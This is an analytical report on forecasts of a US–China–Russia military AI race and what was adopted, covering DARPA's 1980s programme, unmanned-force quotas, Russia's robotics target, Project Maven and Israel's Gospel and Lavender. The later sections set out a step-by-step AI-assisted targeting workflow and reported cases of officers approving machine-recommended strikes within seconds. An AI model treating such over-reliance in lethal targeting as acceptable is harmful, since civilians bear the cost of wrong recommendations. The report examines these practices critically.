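# Forecasts of a military AI race between great powers, and what states have adopted since 2023

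## Terms, and how a forecast can be compared with adoption

Since the 1980s, officials and researchers have predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) would become a field of military competition among the United States, China and Russia. These predictions became more prominent after 2014. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and within two months Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would "rule the world". *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), a Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress, cited both statements as signs of a contest. Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues report in *Policy Roundtable* that nearly 88 percent of participants at a University of Pennsylvania colloquium on emerging technologies thought an arms race over military AI was somewhat or very likely within 15 years. This report compares such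 forecasts with what armed forces then did.

### Terms

Military AI is software that does tasks such as recognising objects, ranking targets, navigating or drafting plans for armed forces, whether or not it is part of a weapon. One example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in April 2017 to pick out hostile activity in drone video. It is not always clear which systems qualify. Missy Cummings, who contributed an essay to the roundtable, excludes the flight controls of military drones because they follow fixed rules, but she counts the Tomahawk cruise missile, a design more than 30 years old, as "primitive AI" because it matches camera images against stored ones. Another analyst could reasonably classify both the other way, so the number of AI systems counted in an arsenal depends partly on the definition used.

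The great powers are the United States, China and Russia. Much of the combat evidence comes from Ukraine, which is not one of them. A drone that works for a Ukrainian brigade shows what is possible, but not that the Pentagon or China's People's Liberation Army has adopted anything.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone would qualify if an operator sent it over a stretch of road and it then found and struck a truck nobody had picked out. A drone with terminal guidance would not, because a human chooses the truck and software steers the drone over the last part of its flight, for instance after jamming has cut the radio link. Steckler (2026) reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that Ukrainian startups have deployed terminal guidance, but that every unmanned system in Ukraine still needs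 at least one human pilot.

The definition follows the Pentagon's, which covers weapons that "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), states have not agreed on a definition in international talks, and the American one depends on the human's role, not on how sophisticated the software is. Some cases are unclear under the American definition. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* raises the possibility that this covers a drone whose computer vision recognises a particular formation. The definition may also change. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive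 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. A new definition can change whether a forecast about autonomous weapons is true, even if the weapons themselves stay the same.

A decision-support system gathers data and proposes targets or actions for humans to approve. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, the American targeting and intelligence platform that grew out of Project Maven. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Frequently asked questions* lists human over-reliance on such systems among their dangers. If an officer approves whatever the system proposes, it differs little in practice from an autonomous weapon.

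A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so that they respond. Suppose the United States buys thousands of drones to defend Taiwan. Planners in Beijing have to allow for those drones attacking Chinese ports, so they buy more air defences and drones. This can happen even if neither side wants a war. In Cummings's account, neither side even needs the technology, since a state can pretend to have advanced AI and push its rivals into expensive imitation. A security dilemma does not always produce an arms race, which is abnormally fast growth in rival states' military spending or forces, with each state's growth driving the other's.

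### Five stages of adoption

Adoption has five stages: announced, funded, fielded, used in combat, and decisive. A speech or an order is enough for a system to count as announced. It is funded when a government has committed money to it, and fielded when ordinary units, rather than a test team, have it. It is decisive if it did much to settle the outcome of a campaign or a war.

Many programmes in the news are at the first stage. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026, and two months later Pentagon officials were still setting deadlines to firm it up (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

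Maven has gone further, and its record runs through the whole scale:

- Announced: the Pentagon launched the project in April 2017.
- Funded: by 2019 it was moving Maven into its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which had a six-year budget of $1.75 billion.
- Fielded and used in combat: these two stages nearly coincided, because the project's first job was to help identify insurgent targets in Iraq and Syria. In the war with Iran, the platform sped up targeting while American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.
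- Decisive: no. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, finds that the faster strikes brought no strategic success and did not change how the United States fights. He compares the count of targets to the count of sorties over Vietnam, which was also large.

People could cite the same 13,000 strikes to support either a 2017 prediction that AI would help choose targets in a major war or a prediction that AI would win the war. The first prediction was right, but the second was wrong, at least in Iran.

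### What makes a forecast checkable

A checkable forecast contains a claim, a quantity and a date, as in "Robots will drive half of the army's supply trucks by 2030." The forecast "Robots will transform the army" makes a vague claim and gives no quantity or date.

Kott and Perconti (2018), two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, encountered this difference when they collected forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 for *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They left out a 1992 assessment by the strategist Andrew Krepinevich, which they thought prescient, because it gave no date. They also excluded phrases such as "growing role of information". That left 81 statements from five sources, one of them an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists and technologists scored the statements, with partial credit for near misses, and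 Kott and Perconti rated the overall accuracy as quite high.

Kott and Perconti's success rate is partly due to their scoring rule. They counted a technology as having arrived if anyone in the world had a fully tested system, had put it on sale, or was using it even experimentally. They chose this rule because armies often put off fielding a new weapon until a war forces them to, and they wanted to judge the technology apart from the politics. In an earlier study they cite, Fye and coworkers (2013) checked whether technological events happened close to the predicted year, and found a success rate of 14 percent for forecasts looking 11 years or more ahead. The two studies covered different forecasts, so the gap has more than one cause, but it is plainly easier for a technology to exist somewhere by 2020 than to arrive close to a predicted year.

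Forecasts about military AI make five kinds of claim, and each needs its own evidence.

- Technical feasibility: can anyone build it? General Paul Selva, then the second-ranking US officer, argued in about 2016 that the United States might be a decade away from being able to build a robot that decides when to shoot and whom to kill. He added that it had no plans to build one, so an empty arsenal in 2026 does not refute him. Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, thought the robot was probably still close to a decade away when he revisited the claim; see O'Hanlon (2022), in *Military Innovation and Technological Change*. In about five years the expected date had slipped by about five years.
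- Pace of fielding: how soon do ordinary units get it? Steckler expects habit, procurement rules and a weak industrial base to slow the US military down unless a major war comes.
- Spending: how much money goes in, and is a rival's spending the reason? The colloquium's arms race is mostly a claim of this kind.
- Who gains: which states end up stronger? O'Hanlon warned that China or Russia might soon set the pace in AI.
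- Effect on war: does fighting itself change? Hegseth's AI strategy contains the claim that AI will "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade".

Writers often confuse claims about feasibility, fielding and the outcome of a war. A successful test flight is good evidence that a system is feasible, weak evidence about fielding, and almost no evidence about who would win a war.

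Statements about the future also serve different purposes. Selva made a prediction, which events can prove wrong. China's 2030 goal is a target. It records what a government wants, and if China misses it, the cause may be poor execution rather than poor foresight. A warning describes a harm in the hope of preventing it. Paul Scharre, another contributor to the roundtable, warned that the perception of a race would push states to deploy unsafe AI. If states listen and hold back, and the harm never comes, he was not wrong to warn of it. O'Hanlon made a conditional forecast, writing that if a military revolution happens between 2022 and 2040, digital technology will drive it. Only a revolution in that period with some other cause could prove him wrong. Kott and Perconti rewrote conditional statements as unconditional ones before scoring them, which made the scoring possible but held some forecasters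 to stronger claims than they had made.

### O'Hanlon and the "revolution in military affairs"

The revolution in military affairs predicted in the 1990s is one forecast that can be compared with adoption. The term means a change in technology, fighting methods and organisation so deep that older ways of fighting stop working. The idea began with Soviet theorists, who feared in the 1970s and 1980s that American sensors linked to precise weapons would cancel out the Soviet advantage in numbers. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, adapted it. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, stresses that Marshall believed technology only makes a revolution possible, and that militaries need new concepts of operation and often new organisations to carry it out. The use of guided bombs in the 1991 Gulf War made the idea popular. Enthusiasts argued that rocketry, ground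 vehicles and much else were starting to improve as fast as computing power, which doubled every 18 to 24 months under Moore's law. Some wanted to cut American forces overseas to pay for the new weapons.

O'Hanlon doubted it, and in a book published in 2000 he estimated how far each of 29 technologies would advance by 2020. He checked each one against basic physics and the research literature, and consulted the weapons laboratories. He rated the expected advances as "moderate" (an improvement of a few percent to perhaps 20 percent), "high" (roughly 50 to 100 percent) or "revolutionary" (forces could do important things they could not previously attempt). *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (O'Hanlon, 2018) assesses those forecasts.

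| Forecast made in 2000 | Number of technologies | O'Hanlon's revised grades, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 (computer hardware, computer software) | Both unchanged |
| High | 8 | 7 lowered to moderate; robotics raised to revolutionary |
| Moderate | 19 | 17 unchanged; missiles and radar and radio sensors raised to high |

O'Hanlon gave himself an A-minus. He has a good case on the central question, since most military technology did improve slowly and computers did not. Tanks, ships, fuels and explosives in 2018 were much like those in 2000. His individual forecasts look less impressive, as 19 of the 29 held up and none of the eight "high" forecasts did. A forecaster who wrote "moderate" for every item would have matched 24 of the final grades but missed computers, the most important item on the list, so counting hits is a poor way to judge a forecast. O'Hanlon also graded his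 own forecasts, and he calls the grades subjective.

O'Hanlon's two admitted misses are more useful than the score. He underrated robotics because growing computing power and miniaturisation together achieved more than he could see by looking at each alone, and because the wars after 2001 gave American forces urgent reasons to use drones. He also failed to foresee how vulnerable to hacking armed forces would make themselves by putting computers into everything. In both cases he was roughly right about the direction of the technology but did not foresee what military organisations would do with it. O'Hanlon draws this lesson in *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040* (2018), where he repeats the exercise with ten new categories, including AI.

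The method suits forecasts of what will be feasible over about 20 years, since major weapons take that long to develop and many of the next generation are already in the laboratory. The F-35 fighter, for example, was already under development in 2000. The method is of little use for predicting the pace of fielding or spending, and of even less use for predicting who gains. Military AI is hard to forecast this way because AI is mostly useful in combination with other things.

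Comparing forecasts with adoption cannot settle whether a military revolution has happened. CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* found in February 2024 that drones had not revolutionized the war in Ukraine, partly because each side kept adapting to the other. Two years later Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, argued in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026) that huge numbers of cheap, precise drones had broken the old doctrines of manoeuvre and air superiority. O'Hanlon now takes a position between the two. According to Laird (2026), in *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force*, he said in August 2026 that the war had "revolutionized the close fight", but attributed this to the static front. Drones did change a great deal between 2024 and 2026, which explains part of the disagreement. The rest is about how much of war has to change before it counts as a revolution,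 and more data from the front will not resolve that.

### Limits of the evidence, and why 2023

Secrecy limits how well forecasts can be compared with adoption. The Pentagon's AI strategy was classified in 2019, and China and Russia disclose less than the United States. Kott and Perconti's experts found open sources good enough for their scoring, but only after the two researchers had removed technologies too sensitive to judge that way. A lack of public evidence that a system has been fielded is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't been, and weakest for China.

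Even public records are hard to interpret. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2019 that the US defence budget had no separate line for AI, so the money was spread across programmes with general titles. AI is also harder to count than missiles or ships because it usually comes as software inside other systems, and sellers and ministries have an incentive to apply the label broadly.

The people who know most about military AI usually have an interest in reporting success. An official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies the US military with imagery analysis, said that computer vision had raised targeting from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that adding the language model Claude had raised it to 5,000. Those numbers may well be right, but they measure speed and don't show how many of the targets were correct or worth striking. Eric Schmidt, the former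 Google chief executive, who has founded companies that make AI drones, told Noema in *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here* that AI and drones are the largest revolution in military affairs in history. Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. In January 2026, for example, the head of The Fourth Law, a startup that makes autonomous drones, called the state of drone swarming "overstated".

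The best reason to start the comparison in 2023 is that most of the well-known forecasts were made before then, so they could not have been fitted to what came after. That year also began with a change in US policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) took effect on 25 January and was the first major update to the Pentagon's directive since 2012, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was nearly a year old by then, and ChatGPT had been public for two months, so the period includes both the largest testing ground for drones and the new general-purpose models. None of these reasons is conclusive. Some adoption came earlier, including Maven's first use in Iraq and Syria, and a count that began strictly in 2023 would miss forecasts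 that had already come true.

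## Official targets for robotic forces, 1983 to 2017

Governments made some of the earliest forecasts about military AI by setting targets. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, promised three intelligent machines. Congress set quotas for unmanned aircraft and ground vehicles in 2000, and Russian officials reportedly adopted a quota in the mid-2010s. Nearly all of the deadlines have passed.

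### Strategic Computing

On 28 October 1983 DARPA proposed spending about $600 million over five years on computers that could see, understand speech and reason. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) anticipated "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" that could scout and attack over long distances, and said the new computers "could fundamentally change the nature of future conflicts".

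DARPA wanted machines that could adapt on the spot, which existing computers could not do, and it gave an example from a recent war. One side's air-defence radar was supposed to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre. The other side began sending aircraft in groups of four, which split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar's software aimed at the middle of the group and lost all four. Programmers took several days to recreate the problem at home, write a fix and fly it out to the front.

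DARPA also needed a rival to justify the money. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, show that the choice of rival changed with the audience. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, first cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, a state programme to build intelligent computers. He noted in September 1982 that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on this kind of AI. His draft of May 1983 replaced Japan with the Soviet Union, and in the published plan DARPA promised defences against "massed forces", which then meant mainly the Soviet army.

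DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, revived the idea of a technology race with Japan before Congress, although he and Kahn had visited the country and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong technical path. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted. A senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee was so worried about Japan that he wanted DARPA to spend substantially more than the $50 million Cooper had requested for the first year.

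Cooper also insisted on showcase machines. Kahn wanted to fund research and let the uses emerge, because nobody can schedule a breakthrough. Cooper was sure that Congress would not approve hundreds of millions of dollars without military products and a timetable. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate and Battle Management*, the DARPA manager Clinton Kelly helped outline three systems, one for each armed service, that the research seemed likely to yield and that would intrigue the services.

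| System | What DARPA specified in 1983 | What came of it | Highest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle (Army) | Travel up to 50 km cross-country at up to 60 km/h, plan its own route, identify targets and report back | Followed roads and avoided obstacles at a test site near Denver; DARPA cancelled it | Funded |
| Pilot's associate (Air Force) | Converse with a combat pilot, monitor the aircraft and advise on tactics in real time | Some useful components; DARPA cancelled the rest | Funded |
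| Battle management (Navy) | Infer enemy intentions, propose and simulate responses, write the operations plan | A planning system at Pearl Harbor and another on the carrier *Carl Vinson* | Fielded |

The land vehicle was the most ambitious of the three. DARPA estimated that it would need to process 10 to 100 billion instructions a second to see. The most powerful conventional computers of the day managed 30 to 40 million, so DARPA needed a computer at least 250 times as fast. It also wanted the computer to take up no more than 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt.

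Besides its problems with speed, the vehicle that Martin Marietta built had trouble recognizing the road. It could distinguish tarmac from dirt until heavier traffic tracked dirt onto the tarmac. In autumn, low sunlight glittering on pebbles in the road surface disrupted the vision system. Researchers tried four road-following programs. The first sometimes calculated that the road had folded back under the vehicle, the second worked only on flat ground, and the third failed on curves. The fourth handled curves but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. Time reported that the vehicle also misidentified shadows as logs and made errors at intersections.

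DARPA's timetable of public demonstrations probably made things worse. Martin Marietta's engineers ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration. With so little time, they chose software that would pass the next demonstration over software that would work in general. One obstacle-avoidance program worked only on roads, so its makers could not test it in a parking lot. University researchers were supposed to try riskier ideas on the vehicle but could rarely get access to it.

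The naval systems did better, partly because they did not have to interpret images and a human officer checked their results. By 1987 the system at Pearl Harbor could do in 90 minutes work that took the Pacific Fleet's staff 15 hours, and the Navy was using it routinely to track which ships were ready to sail. This decision-support system predated Project Maven by about 30 years. The naval systems still fell well short of the plan. The shipboard version could not run in real time, and its developers at Carnegie Mellon University had to build it with made-up data because they had no security clearances.

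Strategic Computing also produced DART, a program for planning the loading of military transport, which American forces used in the 1991 Gulf War. DART was a later addition to the programme's original list. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that it alone repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI under the programme, but they present this as hearsay, and it is best read that way.

DARPA planned to spend $50 million on the programme in 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986. But Congress was cutting budgets by 1986, and the programme had only about $104 million that year and $102 million in 1987. Its budget peaked at $132 million in 1988, and its total cost from 1983 to 1993 was just over $1 billion. Some insiders blame the cuts in the middle years for the disappointing results. Because of the cuts, the land vehicle never got the parallel computers its engineers had been expecting.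 But the cuts can't fully explain the results, since speech recognition met or exceeded its goals under the same budget while computer vision did not.

Two members of a Defense Science Board panel had foreseen this. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360, complained in 1984 that the plan favoured "the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the do-able". Robert Everett, the president of the research company MITRE, thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than faster computers. Their dissent appeared in an appendix after funding had begun. By the end of the decade DARPA had turned to high-performance computing for scientific problems, and Congress never asked for an account of the machines it had funded.

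### One third unmanned by 2010 and 2015

Congress set the next targets in section 220 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2001, which became law in October 2000. The section made it "a goal of the Armed Forces" to field "unmanned, remotely controlled technology" so that "one-third of the aircraft in the operational deep strike force aircraft fleet" would be unmanned by 2010 and "one-third of the operational ground combat vehicles" by 2015.

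This target was easier to meet than DARPA's because its wording was "remotely controlled". A bomber flown remotely by a pilot in Nevada would have counted, so the armed forces could have met the target without any AI. Congress also called it a "goal" and attached no penalty for missing it.

In 2010 the Air Force had about 160 long-range bombers (B-1s, B-2s and B-52s). All of them had crews, as did the fighters that would have joined them in deep strikes, which are attacks on targets far behind the lines of an enemy who can shoot back. The Pentagon had cancelled its main programme for a jet-powered combat drone in 2006. Counting the armed Predator and Reaper drones over Afghanistan would raise the unmanned share, but those were slow aircraft that depended on the enemy lacking serious air defences.

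The ground goal also failed completely. None of the Army's tanks, Bradley fighting vehicles or Strykers was unmanned in 2015. American troops had used thousands of small robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, mostly to inspect and destroy bombs, but these were not combat vehicles. The Army's main plan for larger ones was part of Future Combat Systems, a modernisation programme whose vehicles Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled in 2009. In late 2026 American bombers and tanks still carry crews. Both goals reached the funded stage, since the Pentagon paid for prototypes, but neither produced a fielded force.

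The 2015 goal did have one useful effect, as DARPA cited it when organising races for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished the first race, in 2004. Five finished the second, in 2005, over a course of more than 200 km. That was four times the distance DARPA had specified for its land vehicle in 1983, although the racers followed a marked route and did not have to hide, scout or fight. Engineers had shown within five years of the law that a vehicle could drive itself across a desert, but the Army did not turn that into a combat vehicle in the ten years that remained.

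### Putin's remark and Russia's 30 percent

Putin's sentence about AI is the best-known official statement on this subject, but it set no target. He said it on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, at a televised event for pupils in Yaroslavl about choosing a career. According to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), more than a million schoolchildren were expected to watch, and they saw videos about nuclear icebreakers, a space launch centre and telemedicine. Putin didn't mention AI in his opening remarks, and it came up only later, when he was talking with students.

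Associated Press' *Putin* (2017) quotes Vladimir Putin as saying that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". He added that nobody should have a monopoly. In a fuller version in GantNews, he promised that if Russia came to lead in AI, it would share the technology, as it did with nuclear technology. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, noted that some "more excitable outlets" had turned his remarks into a plan for Russia to take over the world.

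The setting makes the remark less menacing, but a listener in Washington could still reasonably conclude that Putin saw AI as a contest between states. In his opening remarks he had told the pupils that Russia faced fierce competition from countries with more people and better technology, which he was careful to call competitors and not enemies, and that it had to advance to keep its sovereignty.

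The sentence gives no date and no measure of leadership, so it cannot be tested as a forecast. AAP's *Putin* (2017) reports a prediction from the same day that is easier to check: he said that drones would fight future wars, and that a side whose drones had been destroyed would have to surrender. He was right that drones would matter. But Russia and Ukraine have each lost very large numbers of them without surrendering, because both can build more and still have infantry.

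Russia had a numerical target, though its origin is obscure. The earliest traceable version is in a January 2016 post, The Dragon's Tales' *Russia Aims to Have 30% of its Combat Power to be Robotic*. It attributes to Russia's Military Industrial Committee, which oversees arms production, a goal of having remotely controlled and robotic platforms make up about 30 percent of Russian combat power in 2025. Later accounts often give 2030 instead.

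The earlier date is more likely to be the original. The American Foreign Policy Council describes a 2014 Defence Ministry programme titled "Creation of Prospective Military Robotics through 2025", and the programme's last year matches the first published deadline. But Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian military technology, told CNAS (2020) that the programme is classified, so outsiders can't check whether it includes the 30 percent figure, or what it is 30 percent of.

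That second gap makes the target very hard to grade. "Combat power" could mean the number of weapons, their value or the damage they do. Russian officers also disagree on what a robot is. According to *Russian Robotics*, people have applied the word to mass-produced model drones and smart missiles, while one group of military authors would reserve it for systems with AI and a high degree of independence from humans. Official statements from the time do not help much either. In Al Defaiya's *Russian Army to Receive Next Generation Robots by 2025* (2016), a Russian official named Popov says that the Defence Ministry's use of ground robots had tripled since 2011 and that its fleet of aerial drones had grown ninefold, but he gives no starting numbers.

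The Uran-9 shows how far Russia's ground robots were from the goal. It is a tracked vehicle of about ten tonnes with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles, and a human operator drives and fires it by radio from another vehicle. The Russian military tested it in Syria, and in 2018 a researcher from a Defence Ministry institute described the results at a conference in St Petersburg. Operators had lost contact with the robot 17 times for up to a minute, and twice for up to an hour and a half. Among buildings, they could control it from only 300 to 500 metres away, although the designers had promised several kilometres. The cannon malfunctioned, and the robot could not shoot accurately while moving. The researcher expected such robots to need another 10 to 15 years before they were ready for ordinary combat. His account deserves more trust than the manufacturer's because he was reporting failures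 to his own side.

The ministry accepted the Uran-9 into service soon afterwards, but there is no good public evidence that it has fought in Ukraine, and it is fielded in small numbers at best. A source quoted in DefenseMirror's *Russian Military to get Combat Robots by 2025* (2019) expected a newer robot, the Marker, to enter service by 2025, but no public record shows ordinary units using it by then.

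The ground robots that Russian troops do use in combat are smaller and cheaper. They mostly carry ammunition and food to forward positions and bring back wounded soldiers, but they also lay or clear mines, and a few carry weapons. Ukrainian footage from March 2024 shows small tracked robots with grenade launchers advancing near Avdiivka, where Ukrainian drones destroyed them. It is unclear how many ground robots Russia has, but Ukraine's numbers give an idea of what is possible. According to Military Times' *Ukraine to field 25,000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers* (2026), Ukrainian forces carried out more than 9,000 missions with ground robots in March 2026, and their defence minister wants robots to do all frontline logistics.

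Whether Russia met the 30 percent goal depends on whether aerial drones count and how their share is measured. Putin said that Russian troops received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, along with about 4,000 armoured weapons and 180 aircraft and helicopters (Sputnik, 2025). Russia was therefore far past 30 percent a year early by number of items delivered, but far below it by share of tanks and combat aircraft. The most sensible measure would be the share of damage that unmanned weapons do, and by that measure Russia may well have met the goal. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare* quotes Ukraine's commander-in-chief, who attributes up to 70 percent of equipment losses in the war to drones. However, that figure is not specific to Russian drones, and most of the drones are expendable machines under human control rather than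 the robots that planners had in mind in 2014.

### Failed technology, or a goal nobody had to meet

A government can miss a target because the machine doesn't work or because nobody was required to build it. The land vehicle of 1983 is a clear case of a machine that didn't work. Martin Marietta had a contract, money and deadlines, and its engineers worked hard to meet them, but they could not get computer vision to work well enough. The Uran-9 is a similar case, though its problem was radio.

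The 2010 aircraft goal looks much more like the second. The Air Force was already flying aircraft by remote control every day. In testimony published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2014), Air Force leaders said the Secretary of Defense had directed them to keep 65 Predator and Reaper patrols in the air by 2013 to support the war in Afghanistan. They took this target seriously, warning Congress that a delayed budget would put it at risk. At a later hearing, they said they were building up to 65 patrols, with the ability to surge to 85. They also proposed to retire 286 other aircraft while protecting the size of the bomber force, according to the committee. The Air Force expanded its use of drones where a superior had ordered it and a war required it, but kept its crewed bombers.

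It may have been right to do so. No drone in 2010 could get through modern air defences, and buying 80 inadequate ones to meet a quota would have been a waste. But the Pentagon had stopped paying for the programme most likely to produce a good one, so the missed deadline is weak evidence of whether engineers could have built one.

The ground vehicle goal falls in between. The desert races showed that driverless navigation was achievable, but driving through a battle among soldiers, wreckage and civilians is much harder, and nobody had solved that problem by 2015. Russia's case is mixed too. RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition* notes that the first Russian armed drone entered service only in late 2020, about five years before the earlier deadline. The huge growth in drones came after the invasion of Ukraine, when Russian troops were dying for lack of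 them, and nothing public suggests that the 30 percent target had much to do with it.

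## The Third Offset Strategy and AI-assisted targeting

In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced that the Pentagon would look for a "third offset", and his deputy, Robert Work, promoted the idea until he left office in 2017. The Third Offset Strategy was an argument about how the United States could stay ahead of China and Russia, and it set no quota like the one Congress had written into law in 2000. Work thought AI and autonomy would matter more to the strategy than any other technology.

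### Work's bet on human-machine teams

An offset is a way of making up for an enemy's larger numbers without matching them. In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had far more troops in Europe than NATO did. President Eisenhower did not want to pay for an army of equal size, so he relied on nuclear weapons. The nuclear threat became less convincing once the Soviet Union could reply in kind. In the 1970s Harold Brown, then defense secretary, and William Perry, his head of research, turned to guided weapons, stealth aircraft and long-range sensors. One of their projects, Assault Breaker, was meant to use airborne radar to find tank columns far behind the front and missiles to destroy them before they arrived. The United States used several of these systems against Iraq in 1991, though never against the Soviet army.

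Work argued that this second advantage was running out, because China and Russia now had guided missiles of their own and networks of sensors to aim them. China could use its missiles to threaten American aircraft carriers and the airbases in Japan that the United States would need to defend Taiwan. Those missiles cost far less than the ships and aircraft they would destroy. In eastern Ukraine, Russian units were using drones to direct massed artillery while jamming Ukrainian radios. If both sides can hit whatever they find, the side that interprets its sensor data first has the advantage.

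Work expected people and machines together to do this better than either could alone. His favourite example was a 2005 online chess tournament, open to any mix of humans and computers, in which two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had machines. The example is now out of date, since the best chess programs gain little or nothing from a human partner. Work wanted software to sort data and suggest actions, humans to decide, and crewed aircraft and ships to fight alongside unmanned ones. He made exceptions for missile defence and cyberattacks, where people react too slowly. He also predicted that authoritarian governments would prefer full automation because they don't trust their own people.

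The Third Offset is hard to judge as a forecast. Work gave no date by which it would succeed, and only a confrontation with China or Russia could properly test its main claim, that AI would restore an American lead over them. It is easier to check the smaller claim that American commanders would come to rely on software to find and sort targets while people kept the decision to attack. In its budget request for 2017, the Pentagon planned to spend about $18 billion on the strategy over five years, though much of that was for missiles, submarines and electronic warfare. The Trump administration dropped the name after Work left but kept the project he had started in his last months in office.

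### Project Maven's first job

On 26 April 2017 Work signed the order that created Project Maven. American drones in Iraq and Afghanistan had filmed far more than analysts could watch. He gave the new team the narrow task of writing software to pick out objects in video from small and medium-sized drones in the campaign against Islamic State. The first algorithms reached units that December.

The Maven team had about 45 people and was directed by General Jack Shanahan. But the journalist Katrina Manson, who has written a history of the project, told Tech Policy Press that a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, led the daily work and supplied much of the vision. Pentagon officials described Maven as an intelligence tool. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, it was meant from the start to speed up the "kill chain", the process of finding a target, deciding what to do about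 it and attacking. If that is right, Maven's later use in Iran followed the original plan rather than gradually extending it.

Progress was slow at first. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images. In 2021 and 2022, the team narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, which specialises in combining data from many sources, replaced it and built the Maven Smart System.

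### From sensor to strike

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (May 2026) explain how Maven's users could get from the first image of a target, such as a mobile missile launcher, to an attack on it.

1. Sensor data: drones, satellites, radars and intercepted communications supply the raw material. Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, connected its version of Maven to 179 data sources in 2024. The data flow in automatically, but people largely decide where to point the sensors.
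2. Detection: a computer-vision model finds the launcher in the image and draws a yellow box around it. This step is automated, and an analyst can confirm or correct the label.
3. Fusion: the software puts the detection on one map with everything else known about the place, such as radio signals or the position of friendly troops. This is also automated. Cukor says that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing them.
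4. Ranking: the software orders targets by criteria that commanders choose. It also proposes a weapon and a unit for the attack, comparing time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. Human approval: an officer is supposed to check that the target is what the label says and that the attack is lawful. Software does not take this decision, though it may inform it. The Brennan Center says the Pentagon reportedly uses AI even to help judge whether an attack would be legal.
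6. Strike: the officer can order the attack from the same screen, and a crew then launches the weapon.
7. Damage assessment: sensors look at the site again. The software can go through the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, but analysts still have to judge whether the attack achieved its purpose.

The fifth step separates Maven from an autonomous weapon if the officer has time to check and has some information that isn't already on the screen.

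In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the output of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Exercises are easier than war because no real enemy is hiding or shooting back.

Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have probably improved since then, but the Pentagon has not published newer accuracy figures.

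### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

AI-assisted targeting first became a major public controversy during Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Israel isn't a great power, but its systems do much the same job as Maven. The Israeli military has used Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender to recommend people. According to Tech Brew, a former Israeli chief of staff said that one system could generate around 100 targets a day, up from about 50 a year. He was speaking of the shorter Gaza war of 2021, and added that the army attacked about half of the new targets.

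The most serious claims about Lavender come from an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who cited six anonymous intelligence officers. They told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, and that a sample check had found the system wrong in about 10 percent of cases. If both numbers are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The officers also said that commanders had accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant early in the war.

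The army rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

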